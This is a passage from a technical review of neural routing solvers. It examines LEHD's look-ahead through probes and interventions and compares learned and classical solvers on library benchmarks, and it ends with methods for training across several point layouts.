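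These tests all change the number of customers but not the layout. On the X set of CVRPLib, where the layout varies, Huang and colleagues report an average gap of 12.5% for LEHD and 11.5% for POMO. POMO had the larger decoding budget, but a heavy decoder evidently does not always protect against unfamiliar instances.

The light decoder also cannot be the sole cause of POMO's worst failures. POMO uses instance normalisation, which rescales the network's internal values by their mean and spread over the points of a single instance. Yi and colleagues replaced it with batch normalisation, which computes these statistics over many instances, and kept the decoder and the uniform training data. On the CVRP, the average gap fell from 8.30% to 1.24% on stripes and from 7.11% to −0.76% on rings, but only from 3.25% to 2.29% on clusters. The failures on stripes and rings thus depend heavily on the normalisation,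 and the decoder is a more plausible cause of the remaining gap on clusters.

### Look-ahead in LEHD

LEHD recomputes its embeddings at every step, and its attention from the current city concentrates on the cities it will visit over the next several steps. To find out how much of its later route is already present in the network, Askari and colleagues trained linear probes. A probe is a simple formula that tries to read a property from a network's internal values while the network itself stays unchanged. Here it gives each unvisited city $i$ a score

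$$s_i = W_h r_i + b_h,$$

where $r_i$ is the list of 128 numbers that represents the city in one of the decoder's layers, and training fits $W_h$ and $b_h$. The city with the highest score is the probe's guess at LEHD's own choice $h$ steps later. On instances with 100 cities, probes on the fifth of the six decoder layers guessed correctly this often:

| Choice to predict | Next | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
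|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 95.6% | 86.0% | 58.1% | 32.9% | 22.4% |
| Only where LEHD skips the nearest city | 83.4% | 68.4% | 39.4% | 30.1% | 19.7% |

For POMO and the Attention Model, accuracy drops sharply after the next city. The second row shows that the probes do not merely follow a chain of nearest neighbours from the current city. However, the second city may often be the one nearest to the first, and a probe could still exploit this simpler pattern without any plan in the network. A probe can also show only that information is present, not that the network uses it.

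The evidence for use comes from an intervention. Askari and colleagues took the two cities with the highest scores, $a$ and $a'$, forced LEHD to go to $a'$, and noted the four cities it visited after that. They then returned to the original decision and shifted the internal values of those four cities:

$$\tilde r = r + \alpha\,\frac{W_h^{\top}}{\lVert W_h \rVert^2}.$$

This raises the probe's score for a city by exactly $\alpha$, which was 5 in the main experiment. LEHD's preference moved towards $a'$, even though the values of $a$ and $a'$ were unchanged. Shifts applied to cities further along the route had hardly any effect. The change to each city's values was about a quarter of their original size, so the network was working with somewhat unnatural inputs, but random shifts of the same size also had hardly any effect. LEHD's choice of the next city therefore depends on how it represents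 the cities after it. The experiment measured the average change in the difference between the two scores, not how often LEHD would switch its choice.

In a second intervention, Askari and colleagues changed the map instead of the network. They moved each of the cities that would follow $a'$ closer to the one before it, to shorten that branch. This raised LEHD's probability of choosing $a'$, and raised POMO's much less. They used only decisions where $a'$ had a probability above 0.2, because most steps have just one sensible next city.

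### The current city and the start

Both kinds of solver receive the current city and the start of the tour as separate inputs. Askari and colleagues replaced the embedding of one or the other in LEHD with an average embedding. Replacing the current city's embedding affected the next choice far more than replacing the start's.

The start city affects the direction of the remaining route. The researchers also replaced the start city's embedding with that of a city already visited, so that the tour appeared to end there instead. The figures show the share of remaining cities that keep their relative order, compared first with the original route and then with its reverse. The angle is measured at the current city, between the true and false starts.

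| Angle | LEHD, same order | LEHD, reversed | POMO, same order | POMO, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 77% | 15% | 96% | 3% |
| 60–90° | 61% | 30% | 97% | 4% |
| 120–150° | 43% | 49% | 96% | 4% |
| 150–180° | 39% | 54% | 96% | 5% |

If the end of a route moves to the opposite side, LEHD tends to reverse the order in which it visits the remaining cities, which makes sense. POMO keeps almost exactly the same order. It may not need the start's location, because sweeping in one direction leads back there anyway, at least on evenly spread points.

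This contrast does not hold generally. The Attention Model has the same light decoder as POMO, but when it is given a false start on the opposite side, its agreement with the original order falls to 38% in the earlier part of the tour. On the CVRP with 500 customers, a false depot disrupts POMO's routes more than LEHD's. Even for angles under 30°, agreement is 17% for POMO and 50% for LEHD. POMO's insensitivity to the start does not carry over to the CVRP, although Askari and colleagues write that their core findings do.

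They also found that LEHD represents the current city in much the same way across instances. The average cosine similarity between instances, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rises from 0.19 after the encoder to 0.89 in the fourth decoder layer, compared with 0.38 for a random unvisited city in that layer. They suggest that LEHD plans relative to the current city, wherever that is on the map. The evidence is only correlational, and some similarity would arise because the network marks which city is current.

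None of these comparisons separates the effect of a solver's design from that of its training method. LEHD's look-ahead could come from its heavy decoder, from imitation learning, or from both.

### Earlier work on the networks' internal values

Zhang and colleagues intervened on LEHD in 2025, so Askari and colleagues are not quite right to call earlier interpretability studies of routing solvers exclusively correlational. Zhang's group set two of the 128 numbers in each city's final representation to zero, and the gap on 100 cities rose from 0.57% to 60.43%. Removing two other prominent numbers raised it only to 0.62%. Keeping the two important numbers and discarding the other 126 gave a gap of 0.65%. The two important numbers come immediately before the final score, so the intervention shows where the decision is represented but reveals less about how LEHD reaches it.

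Their probing results are consistent with the argument about light decoders. In instances with 20 cities, a linear probe on LEHD's values explained 94% of the variance in the distance between two cities, compared with 25% for the Attention Model and 20% for POMO. When the probe could also multiply the two cities' values together, it explained 93% for the Attention Model and 79% for POMO. All three networks contain the distance information, but extracting it from the light-decoder solvers takes more computation.

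Zhang and colleagues also noticed that the same two numbers matter most in LEHD at 20 and at 100 cities, whereas in the other two solvers the important numbers change with size. They suspected that relying on a few stable numbers helps LEHD generalise, and retrained it with a penalty that encourages this reliance. With the weakest penalty, the gap on TSPLIB fell from 5.26% to 4.94%. With the strongest, it rose to 8.61%, although the gap on 1,000 uniform cities still shrank slightly. If they are right, the benefit seems to apply more to changes in size than to changes in layout.

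In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural TSP Solvers*, Narad, Boussioux and Wagner (2025) studied the encoder of a solver with the Attention Model's design, trained on uniform points. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. To interpret a pattern, they overlaid ten instances and coloured the points by how strongly it responded. Some patterns responded to points on the convex hull, some to points in dense regions, and some to points along lines that divide the square. The encoder picks up local density even without clustered training data, so it probably doesn't fail on clusters because it lacks this information entirely. But Narad and colleagues describe their analysis as primarily correlational, and the patterns they interpreted came from uniform instances, so the same patterns may respond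 differently to clusters.

### Greed or a rigid sweep?

Li and Zhang attribute the failures to a learned preference for the nearest point. Like the rigid sweep, this preference would come from uniform training data and would lengthen tours on clusters, but it would cause different mistakes. If clusters are far apart, a solver that always moves to the nearest unvisited point would finish each cluster before leaving it. The needless jumps that Askari and colleagues attribute to POMO leave clusters that still have unvisited points. Counting these early departures would directly test which explanation fits. Crossings, broken hull orders and large gaps can result from either one.

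The two explanations also predict different tours for points in two parallel rows. A greedy solver zigzags between the rows, while a clockwise sweep gives the optimal tour, because all the points lie on the outline. POMO's gap on Li and Zhang's two-line instances was 10%, the smallest of the six solvers they tested. This is weak evidence for the sweep, because 10% is still far from optimal and random shifts had moved many of the points off their lines.

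Neither explanation accounts for the effect of rotating the map. Rotation doesn't change which point is nearest or whether a sweep runs clockwise. Yet on clustered instances with 100 cities, the Attention Model's best and worst gaps over six orientations differed by 80 percentage points on average, compared with about 12 for POMO and 2.4 for LEHD. The Attention Model and POMO, which have light decoders, must also have learned something about absolute positions in the square that worsens their solutions when the points are unevenly spread.

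LEHD's weak results on the beta and stripe layouts are even harder to explain. Its TSP gaps there were above 5% and larger than POMO's, although it has no rigid sweep and its look-ahead should have made it better than POMO. Greedy selection is not an obvious cause either, because LEHD performs fairly well on clusters and often skips the nearest city.

LEHD's short look-ahead might explain its results on the stripes. On a narrow band, a solver must either visit every point in one pass or leave some for the way back. The right choice depends on how the tour will return, which may be dozens of steps later, but the probes recover only the next four or five steps of LEHD's route. POMO has even less look-ahead, but in Yi and colleagues' tests it built 100 tours from different starting points and kept the best, so it could discard the ones that went wrong.

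On the CVRP beta layouts, LEHD's gap was 2.85% when customers tended towards the edges of the square and 5.94% when nearly all were in a narrow band along the edges. BQ's gap rose from 5.04% to 8.87%, while POMO's was only 2.60% on the narrow-band layout. LEHD and BQ both recompute their embeddings at every step and both learn by imitation, so either feature could explain their shared weakness.

On the expansion layout, LEHD broke the hull order in half of its 100-city tours. With 200 cities, Askari and colleagues found that it did so in fewer than 1% of tours, and its gap fell from 5.16% to 1.52%. Larger instances are not normally easier, so the two sets of instances probably differ in more than size. Comparing them could help to identify the feature that causes LEHD's errors.

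When Askari and colleagues name the layout for their interventions on LEHD, it is the uniform one, on which LEHD does well. Repeating the probes and the steering on stripes and beta layouts could show whether LEHD fails there because it loses its look-ahead, or because it still looks ahead but chooses the wrong route.

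## How the comparison with classical solvers changes

A learned solver that does badly on clustered instances may still be the best choice if classical solvers do even worse on them. The classical solvers' gaps also change with the instances, so the learned solver's drop in performance is not enough to determine which solver is best.

### The same solvers on uniform points and on library instances

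In February 2026, Ba and colleagues tested 17 learned solvers in two evaluations. The first used uniform TSP instances, as is usual, with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cities. A solver's gap is the percentage by which its tours were longer than those found by LKH. Every constructive solver beat nearest neighbour and random insertion at every size for which its developers had published results. The largest gap among these solvers was H-TSP's 8.3% at 10,000 cities, compared with 14.0% for random insertion. Some improvement solvers came close to LKH. The diffusion solver GenSCO had a gap of 0.0003% at 100 cities and 0.033% at 1,000. DRHG, which repeatedly removes parts of a tour and rebuilds them, had a gap of 0.42% at 1,000 cities and 1.8% at 10,000.

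The second evaluation used library instances with up to 100,000 points. The 228 TSP instances come from TSPLIB, maps of countries, circuit layouts and a set of synthetic clusters. The 110 CVRP instances are the X set and ten much larger ones from Belgium. Each learned solver ran with its published weights, which were trained on uniform points, and the constructive solvers built a single greedy solution per instance. An instance counted as unsolved if the solver ran out of memory, needed more than ten hours or had a gap above 100%. The averages cover only the solved instances.

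Each of the four learned solvers in the next table used the same weights and greedy decoding in both evaluations. L2R considers only a reduced set of candidate points at each step, and L2C-Insert learns to insert points anywhere in a partial tour.

| TSP solver | Uniform, 1,000 | Uniform, 10,000 | Library, under 1,000 | Library, 1,000–10,000 | Library, over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 25.0% | 23.9% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 25.0% |
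| Random insertion | 13.1% | 14.0% | 10.6% | 15.3% | 16.4% |
| L2R | 4.5% | 4.8% | 5.9% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| L2C-Insert | 4.8% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 18.1% | 30.9% |
| BQ | 2.3% | – | 5.0% | 19.0% | 52.0% |
| LEHD | 3.1% | – | 4.9% | 20.1% | 49.4% |

The two simple rules are not trained, so their gaps roughly show how much harder the library instances are. Between 1,000 and 10,000 cities, both gaps are only about two percentage points higher than on uniform points. L2R's gap doubles, and L2C-Insert's rises to 18.1%, compared with 4.8% on uniform points at 1,000 cities and 7.8% at 10,000. Size alone cannot explain these increases, so most of them probably come from how the cities are laid out.

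Below 1,000 cities, every constructive solver still beats both simple rules. Between 1,000 and 10,000 cities, random insertion produces shorter tours on average than five of them: LEHD, BQ, L2C-Insert, ELG (18.1%) and ICAM (16.6%). Above 10,000 cities, L2C-Insert, LEHD and BQ lose even to nearest neighbour, though the figures for LEHD and BQ at that size are unreliable because LEHD solved only 11 of the 50 instances and BQ only 4. Leaving out failures also makes a solver's overall average look better. BQ's average of 14.0% is practically the same as random insertion's 14.1%, but it omits 64 instances, most of them among the largest.

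On library instances with 1,000 to 10,000 cities, GenSCO's gap was 35.5%, worse than nearest neighbour's. This is not directly comparable with its excellent results on uniform points, because those used a separate network for each size and a final 2-opt search, while the library test used one network trained on 100-city instances and no 2-opt.

On the CVRP, random insertion fails on most instances, which leaves nearest neighbour as the simple rule to beat:

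| CVRP solver | Under 1,000 customers | 1,000–10,000 | Over 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 21.2% | 15.2% | 11.8% |
| ReLD | 4.1% | 10.2% | 11.3% |
| L2R | 8.2% | 11.6% | 11.1% |
| ELG | 8.0% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| BQ | 8.9% | 20.3% | 41.5% |
| LEHD | 11.3% | 19.2% | 32.8% |
| INViT | 13.2% | 19.0% | 23.9% |
| DGL | 15.3% | 18.0% | 18.7% |
| SIL | 40.0% | 16.1% | 10.8% |

Five of these solvers lose to nearest neighbour on all but the smallest instances. SIL, which can train on very large instances, instead loses on instances with fewer than 10,000 customers. The table uses SIL weights trained on instances with 50,000 customers, but weights trained on 1,000 did no better on the small instances (43.2%), so a mismatch in size is not the whole cause. The two larger groups contain only 11 instances in total, and several solvers failed on some of those, so this ranking is much less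 certain than the one for the TSP.

ReLD, Huang and colleagues' version of POMO with a stronger decoder, stays ahead of nearest neighbour in all three groups, as does L2R. Ba and colleagues point out that both solvers take distances between points as an explicit input. But both beat a rule that uses only distance, so their networks must have learned something more that carries over to new layouts. The survey attributes the other solvers' poor results to narrow training data rather than to a fundamental limit on learned solvers. That may be right, but this evaluation could not test it because none of the solvers had trained on varied layouts.

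Learned solvers compare less well with strong classical solvers. DRHG did best of the learned solvers on the TSP, with a gap of 0.10% below 1,000 cities and 1.46% between 1,000 and 10,000. LKH's gaps were 0.00% and 0.01%, and on the smaller instances it took an average of 8 seconds, compared with 770 for DRHG. On CVRP instances with more than 10,000 customers, a slower version of SIL that keeps rebuilding parts of its solution had a gap of 7.4%, slightly better than HGS's 7.9%. A paper that used only HGS as its baseline could report that SIL beat the classical solver, but AILS-II, a more recent classical solver for large instances, had a gap of 1.6%.

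### FrontierCO

*FrontierCO* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to eight problems: the TSP, the CVRP, two graph problems, two facility location problems, scheduling jobs on machines, and finding the tree of least total weight that connects a set of points. Each problem has an easy set, which the best classical solvers can now handle, and a hard set of open or very demanding instances. Every solver had an hour per instance on one processor core, and the neural ones also had a graphics card.

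The benchmark measures the *primal gap*, which divides the difference between the solver's value and the best-known one by the larger of the two. A tour twice as long as the best-known one has a primal gap of 50%, where the usual optimality gap would be 100%. A solver that returns no valid solution gets 100%. For routing and graph problems, the average primal gaps were:

| Problem | Classical, easy | Best neural, easy | Classical, hard | Best neural, hard |
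|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSP | 0.03% (LKH) | 2.51% (SIL) | 2.89% (LKH) | 21.34% (SIL) |
| CVRP | 0.11% (HGS) | 1.97% (LEHD) | 6.74% (HGS) | 11.35% (SIL) |
| Maximum independent set | 1.51% (KaMIS) | 6.29% (RLNN) | 2.65% (KaMIS) | 5.24% (SDDS) |
| Minimum dominating set | 0.00% (Gurobi) | 66.21% (SDDS) | 0.63% (Gurobi) | 100% (all failed) |

LEHD had primal gaps of 10% on the easy TSP set and 77% on the hard one. The 77% gap reflects size more than layout, because the hard instances have 10,000 to 10 million cities, LEHD runs its decoder once per city, and every instance it could not finish counts as 100%. The easy set is more relevant to changes of layout because it consists of 29 TSPLIB instances with 1,002 to 18,512 cities.

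The CVRP result for SIL seems to contradict the survey, where SIL narrowly beat HGS on the largest instances. Both tests used the Belgian instances, but Feng and colleagues ran SIL with weights trained on 1,000 customers. In the survey, SIL had a gap of 11.5% on the largest instances with those weights, well behind HGS. Whether SIL beats HGS on these instances therefore depends on which of its published weights a researcher uses.

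The maximum independent set problem is to find the largest set of points in a network with no links between them. Two diffusion solvers, DiffUCO and SDDS, did better on the hard graphs for this problem than on the easy ones. DiffUCO's primal gap fell from 9.5% to 6.5% and SDDS's from 11.9% to 5.2%, while the gap of the classical solver KaMIS rose. Both diffusion solvers had trained on graphs from a random model of constraint problems, and the hard graphs come from the same model, which probably explains why the solvers did better on them.

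Graph size is unlikely to explain it. *FrontierCO* lists up to 7,995,464 nodes for the easy graphs, but this appears to be twice the number of edges in a graph. The largest graph in the source collection has 4,000 nodes, and its complement has 3,997,732 edges, exactly half the listed number.

A dominating set is a set of nodes such that every other node is linked to at least one of them, and the aim here is to find the smallest one. A primal gap of 66% means that the neural solver's sets were roughly three times as large as necessary, even on the easy instances. These graphs have up to 675,952 nodes, whereas the usual training graphs have about a thousand.

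Neural solvers did well in some cases. On the hard scheduling instances, two of them came within 1.0% and 1.5% of the best-known schedules in about a minute, while the classical solver CPLEX used its full hour to come within 0.01%. On the easy set of one facility problem, a network that guides the exact solver SCIP halved its primal gap from 6.5% to 3.2%, although the commercial solver Gurobi reached 0.00%. On the hard set, this network and two similar ones all had a primal gap of exactly 55.35%. Perhaps all three ran out of time at the same early solution, before their learned decisions could make a difference. (In two cases a machine-learning method beat the best classical solver, and both times it was a program that a language model had written.)

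Feng and colleagues also compared fast settings, because speed is a common argument for learned solvers. On a TSPLIB instance with 1,002 cities, LKH had a gap of 0.70% after 0.2 seconds, SIL 0.82% after 27 seconds and LEHD 17.0% after 6 seconds. With 18,512 cities, LKH took 5 seconds to reach a gap of 1.2%, while LEHD took more than an hour to reach 29.6%. POMO was faster than LKH in earlier tests because it solved 10,000 small instances together on a graphics card, which doesn't help a user with one large map.

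The heatmap solver DIFUSCO was erratic in the same comparison. Its gap was 3.2% on a map of Germany with 15,112 cities and 30.4% on another with 14,051. LKH's gaps on the same maps were 0.1% and 1.4%. The two maps are similar in size and kind, so a user could hardly have predicted which one DIFUSCO would solve badly.

### Degradation in classical solvers

Classical solvers also perform better on some instances than on others. In the survey, the gap of HGS rose from 0.3% on instances with fewer than 1,000 customers to 7.9% on those with more than 10,000, even though its time limit grew in proportion to the number of customers. The gap of AILS-II rose only from 0.6% to 1.6%. The design of HGS evidently suits small instances better, although nobody trained it on them.

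LKH after automatic tuning is a closer parallel to learned solvers, since tuning fits its settings to a training set. Liu and colleagues found that tuned LKH also degrades when the layout changes. They then tested it on 30 real instances with 1,000 to 10,000 cities, ten each from TSPLIB, circuit design and national maps. They compared it with the hybrid NeuroLKH and with EAX at its default settings. The training and tuning data had 1,000 points per instance and were uniform, clustered or an equal mixture. Each solver ran ten times on each instance, with an hour for each run.

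The gaps published for this experiment need a correction. The table gives them in percent, but the numbers are parts per ten thousand, as one entry shows. On the instance d1655, whose optimal tour has a length of 62,128, LKH tuned on uniform points found the optimum in nine runs out of ten and has a listed gap of 0.0161. If the tenth tour was one unit too long, the average gap is 0.1 / 62,128, which is 0.0161 per ten thousand. Most of the differences between these solvers are therefore small fractions of a percent, and the number of runs that found an optimal tour separates them more clearly. Adding up the 300 runs of each solver gives:

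| Solver | No tuning | Uniform data | Clustered data | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH | 117 | 121 | 111 | 75 |
| NeuroLKH | – | 99 | 145 | 153 |
| EAX | 233 | – | – | – |

Tuning on synthetic instances gave LKH no real advantage on these maps, and tuning on the mixture reduced its successes by a third. The learned component generalised better when it had trained on clustered or mixed data. Liu and colleagues write that NeuroLKH consistently beat LKH tuned on the same training set, but with uniform data NeuroLKH had 99 successes and tuned LKH had 121. On the national maps, LKH tuned on uniform points succeeded 29 times and the best version of NeuroLKH 18 times.

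NeuroLKH's worst failure was on fl3795, a TSPLIB drilling pattern. None of its three versions found the optimum in any run, and the one trained on mixed data had an average gap of 2.76%. LKH tuned on clustered points found the optimal tour in all ten runs, within about ten seconds on average. The classical search can apparently fail to correct a network's mistakes when the network leaves the correct edges out of LKH's candidate list.

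EAX did best by a wide margin without any tuning, but untuned LKH was more reliable on two TSPLIB instances. EAX never solved the first, which untuned LKH solved every time. It solved the second only once, while every version of LKH found the optimum in all ten runs.

These libraries somewhat favour classical solvers. Liu and colleagues note that developers of classical solvers have generally tested them on instances from real applications, while developers of learned solvers have mostly used random ones. The designs of LKH and EAX therefore partly reflect what worked well on instances like those in the libraries. Both solvers also do very well on synthetic points, but library instances differ less from the instances used to develop them than from the training data of a network trained only on points drawn uniformly from a square.

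### How much the search contributes

When a solver combines a network with a classical search, good results on new instances may come mostly from the search. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, raised this objection to heatmap solvers for large TSPs. The search in these solvers is called Monte Carlo tree search, but it exchanges edges much as LKH does. It first favours edges with high heatmap values, then raises the weight of edges that have led to shorter tours.

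Training the network does not involve this search. The network learns to minimise a substitute objective, such as the difference between its heatmap and the optimal tour, because the search is slow and has no usable gradient. A heatmap can therefore score well in training without being a good guide for the search. To find out how much the network adds, Xia and colleagues replaced it with a formula they call SoftDist:

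$$\Phi_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}},$$

where $\Phi_{ij}$ is the heatmap value of the edge from point $i$ to point $j$, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them and $\tau$ controls how strongly the formula favours short edges. They chose $\tau$ by trying different values and running the full search with each. On uniform instances with 500 to 10,000 cities, SoftDist beat most of the learned heatmaps and was about as good as DIFUSCO's. All the heatmap solvers, including SoftDist, did considerably worse than LKH in the same time.

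Min (2024), in *Comment on paper*, disputes the first result. Yimeng Min is a co-author of UTSP, one of the solvers in the comparison. On 1,000 cities, UTSP's heatmap led to a gap of 1.65% and SoftDist's to 1.73%, in almost the same time when saving and loading files is excluded for both. Min also objects that only SoftDist was tuned. Both fair points undermine the claim that SoftDist beats UTSP at this size. But a trained network's lead of 0.08 percentage points over a formula with one adjustable number supports the broader criticism more than it refutes it.

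The experiments with SoftDist used only uniform points, and the formula may not transfer well to other distributions. The best values of $\tau$ were 0.0066 for 500 cities, 0.0051 for 1,000 and 0.0018 for 10,000, each about a third of the average distance to the nearest neighbour. At 1,000 cities, if a city's two nearest neighbours are at their average distances, the nearest gets 4.7 times the weight of the second. In a cluster whose points are ten times closer together, the same $\tau$ reduces that ratio to 1.2, so the heatmap hardly distinguishes between the two neighbours.

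The untrained heatmap of *Beyond the Heatmap*, which did better than DIFUSCO's on clustered instances of 500 cities, avoids this problem by using each neighbour's rank instead of its distance. Tuning the search for it also needs little data. The gap on uniform instances of 1,000 cities was 0.87% after tuning on 64 uniform instances and 0.86% after tuning on 256.

The survey's results for GFACS, which uses a network to guide a simulated ant colony, show a similar dependence on search. Its gap on library instances below 1,000 cities was 0.72% with local search, but 31.6% without local search in the final round, which is worse than nearest neighbour. The first figure is based on the best tour of the whole run and the second on only the best of the final round, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

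Networks can still improve a weak search. In *FrontierCO*, 2-opt alone had a primal gap of 20.1% on the easy TSP instances, and DIFUSCO followed by 2-opt had 4.2%. However, the comparison doesn't include a distance formula like SoftDist followed by 2-opt, which might have produced much of the same improvement. The NeuroLKH results are better evidence that a network can help on real maps, because NeuroLKH improved a search that was already strong.

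### The case for specialists

All these comparisons treat performance on unfamiliar instances as the main test. Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025), in *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, argue that a learned solver should mainly be good at the distribution it trained on. No fast solver can be expected to do well on every instance of an NP-hard problem, and a network of fixed size has to give up some quality on some instances to gain it on others. A delivery company also serves many of the same customers repeatedly, in different combinations. Standard generators don't reproduce this because they draw new locations for every instance.

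The experiment used fixed pools of 200, 500 or 10,000 locations, with uniform, exploded, rotated or clustered layouts. In the clustered CVRP pools, half of the customers were clustered. Each training or test instance was a random selection of 100 locations from a pool, and for the CVRP the depot stayed the same. Four learned solvers trained on these instances and then solved 128 new ones from the same pool. LKH and HGS had equal time limits of 0.7, 5 or 50 seconds per instance, and solvers that finished early used the remaining time for a simple local search.

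On the TSP, BQ came within about 0.15% of LKH on all four pools of 10,000 locations, even with the shortest limit. No learned solver clearly beat LKH. The best result was a gap of −0.01%. On the CVRP, clear reversals occurred on only one pool, the half-clustered one with 10,000 locations, where the gaps relative to HGS were:

| Solver | 0.7 seconds | 5 seconds | 50 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | −2.56% | −3.93% | −3.94% |
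| POMO with beam search and further training during the test | −2.56% | −2.54% | −4.22% |
| NeuOpt | 6.09% | 0.36% | −1.97% |
| BQ | 6.15% | 3.16% | 3.05% |
| LKH | 0.58% | 0.38% | 0.22% |

The paper's text reports negative gaps for NeuOpt at all three limits and a negative gap for BQ on a smaller CVRP pool, but its tables show neither result.

The reversals are hard to believe. If a solution is 4.22% shorter than the one HGS found, the HGS solution is at least 4.4% longer than the optimum. That would be a surprisingly poor result after 50 seconds on only 100 customers, since HGS averaged a gap of 0.3% on the X instances below 1,000 customers in the survey. LKH's solutions would have to be slightly worse still on the same instances. It seems more likely that the learned and classical solvers were not given exactly the same problem, for instance because of rounding or a limit on the number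 of vehicles.

The evidence that repeated customers help is also mixed. Thyssens and colleagues trained three of the solvers both on the pool and, as usual, on new locations from the same layout. Training on the pool gave smaller gaps in 11 of the 12 comparisons on rotated and exploded layouts, but in only 2 of the 12 on uniform and clustered ones. BQ also did worse on a smaller pool, which should have been easier to learn if repetition were the main benefit. Its gap on the TSP with the shortest limit was 3.1% for an exploded pool of 200 locations and 0.15% for one of 10,000.

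LKH and HGS apparently kept their standard settings while the networks were specialised to the pool. A fair comparison of specialised solvers would also tune the classical solvers to the pool. Liu and colleagues note that tuning LKH generally takes much less computing time than training a network.

The practical objection to a specialist solver is that a company's customers change. Liu and colleagues give the example of a delivery firm that has many past instances from one city and then expands to another with a different size, traffic and customer distribution. Thyssens and colleagues concede that learned solvers remain sensitive to such shifts, and their own test includes no new customers. The firm could retrain its solver, and Ba and colleagues suggest that a few examples may be enough to adapt a network, but the firm would first have to notice the change and then collect those examples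 while already serving the new city. EAX found the most optimal tours on the real maps without any of this preparation.

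## What broader training and changed architectures recover

Researchers have tried to make learned solvers more robust by training them on more varied layouts and by changing the network's design. If narrow training data causes the degradation, the same network should do better on new layouts after training on several. If the design is at fault, a changed design should do better even when trained only on uniform points. Both approaches have worked in part, and some of POMO's worst failures disappear with either one.

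### Three training objectives

Write $L_k(\theta)$ for the average loss on layout $k$ of a network with weights $\theta$. There are three common ways to combine the losses on several layouts:

| Objective | Formula | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | $\min_\theta \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta)$ | The average over the chosen layouts |
| Worst group | $\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta)$ | The layout with the highest loss |
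| Meta-learning | $\min_\theta \sum_k w_k L_k\big(\theta - \eta \nabla L_k(\theta)\big)$ | The result after a little more training on one layout |

The shares $w_k$ sum to one, and $\eta$ is the size of a training step. The meta-learning formula is the standard one with a single extra step, though in practice training may use many such steps.

Suppose 90% of the instances are uniform and 10% are clustered. One network has a gap of 0.2% on uniform instances and 2.2% on clustered ones, and another has 0.4% on both. Both average 0.4%, so they score equally under the mixture objective, but the second scores better under the worst-group objective. Either could score better under meta-learning, depending on how fast each improves with training on one layout. None of the three objectives includes layouts missing from the list. A network can do well on those only if they resemble the listed ones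 or if it has become a better solver in general.

### Robust training and distillation

In *Learning to Solve Routing Problems via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the worst-group objective to POMO and to a heatmap solver that learns by imitation. They treated uniform instances as the typical group and added a minority of instances from one of five other layouts. For the tests on TSPLIB and CVRPLib, they also trained on all six layouts together.

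Training alternates between updating the network and updating the importance of each group. The network trains on batches from a randomly chosen group, with steps in proportion to that group's importance, and then the groups with higher losses gain importance. The solver does not need to know an instance's group at test time. Yuan Jiang and colleagues report better average and worst-group results than the original solvers. They also added a layer that processes each point together with its nearest neighbours, so the gain does not come from the training objective alone.

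When the loss is tour length, as in their formula for reinforcement learning, the objective can prioritise the wrong group. *Towards Generalization-Oriented Models for Vehicle Routing Problems with Mixture-of-Experts* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists LKH3 tours averaging 7.75 in length on uniform 100-city instances and 3.67 on clustered ones. A network whose tours on the clustered instances were twice as long as necessary would still have its longest tours on the uniform ones. Taken literally, the objective would then give more weight to the uniform group, on which the network was already doing well. Comparing optimality gaps avoids this problem, and comparing each gap with the specialist's would also account for differences in difficulty.

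AMDKD, short for Adaptive Multi-Distribution Knowledge Distillation, does use gaps. Bi, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Models for Vehicle Routing Problems via Knowledge Distillation*, first train three specialists, or teachers, on uniform, clustered and mixed layouts. A single student network then learns from one teacher at a time. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}}\right),$$

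where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the usual reinforcement learning loss, $\alpha$ sets the balance, and KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next point are from the teacher's. The student builds the training tours itself. It therefore learns how the teacher would continue from partial tours that its own choices produce, including bad ones.

At first, all three layouts are equally likely to come next. Later, the probability of each is proportional to $e^{\text{gap}}$, where the gap is the student's current gap to LKH on 1,000 test instances of that layout. If the gap is in percent, a layout whose gap is one percentage point larger than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to come next.

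The student uses 64-dimensional embeddings instead of a teacher's 128, so it has about 60% fewer weights. Bi and colleagues found that larger students usually did better, so part of any drop in performance on uniform instances may come from the smaller network rather than the wider training data.

### Meta-learning and mixtures of experts

Miao and colleagues describe two methods that apply meta-learning to routing, one by Sahil Manchanda and colleagues in 2022 and the other by Jianan Zhou and colleagues in 2023. Both aim to find weights that can adapt to a new distribution with little further training. Zhou's solver, Omni-VRP, is meant to handle changes in both size and layout, but a zero-shot test runs it without the adaptation it was designed for.

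Miao's group built R2E-IG, a solver based on POMO. It replaces a standard part of each layer with eight small networks, called experts, and a ninth that is always active. A router activates three of the eight. It chooses them separately for each point in the encoder, and once for the whole instance in the decoder, based on a learned summary of the layout. The solver trains on the same three layouts as AMDKD, and layouts with larger gaps and losses make up a larger share of each batch.

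The following gaps are for 1,000 instances of each layout, with 100 cities per instance. All solvers used greedy decoding on eight copies of each instance. Miao and colleagues retrained POMO on uniform points and AMDKD on the three layouts, but used published weights for Omni-VRP.

| Layout | POMO | AMDKD | Omni-VRP | R2E-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.19% | 0.39% | 1.27% | 0.17% |
| Clustered | 2.16% | 0.32% | 1.39% | 0.31% |
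| Mixed | 1.04% | 0.35% | 2.21% | 0.36% |
| Expansion | 0.73% | 0.59% | 1.51% | 0.49% |
| Explosion | 0.23% | 0.26% | 1.06% | 0.16% |
| Grid | 0.20% | 0.39% | 1.28% | 0.19% |
| Implosion | 0.20% | 0.39% | 1.23% | 0.17% |

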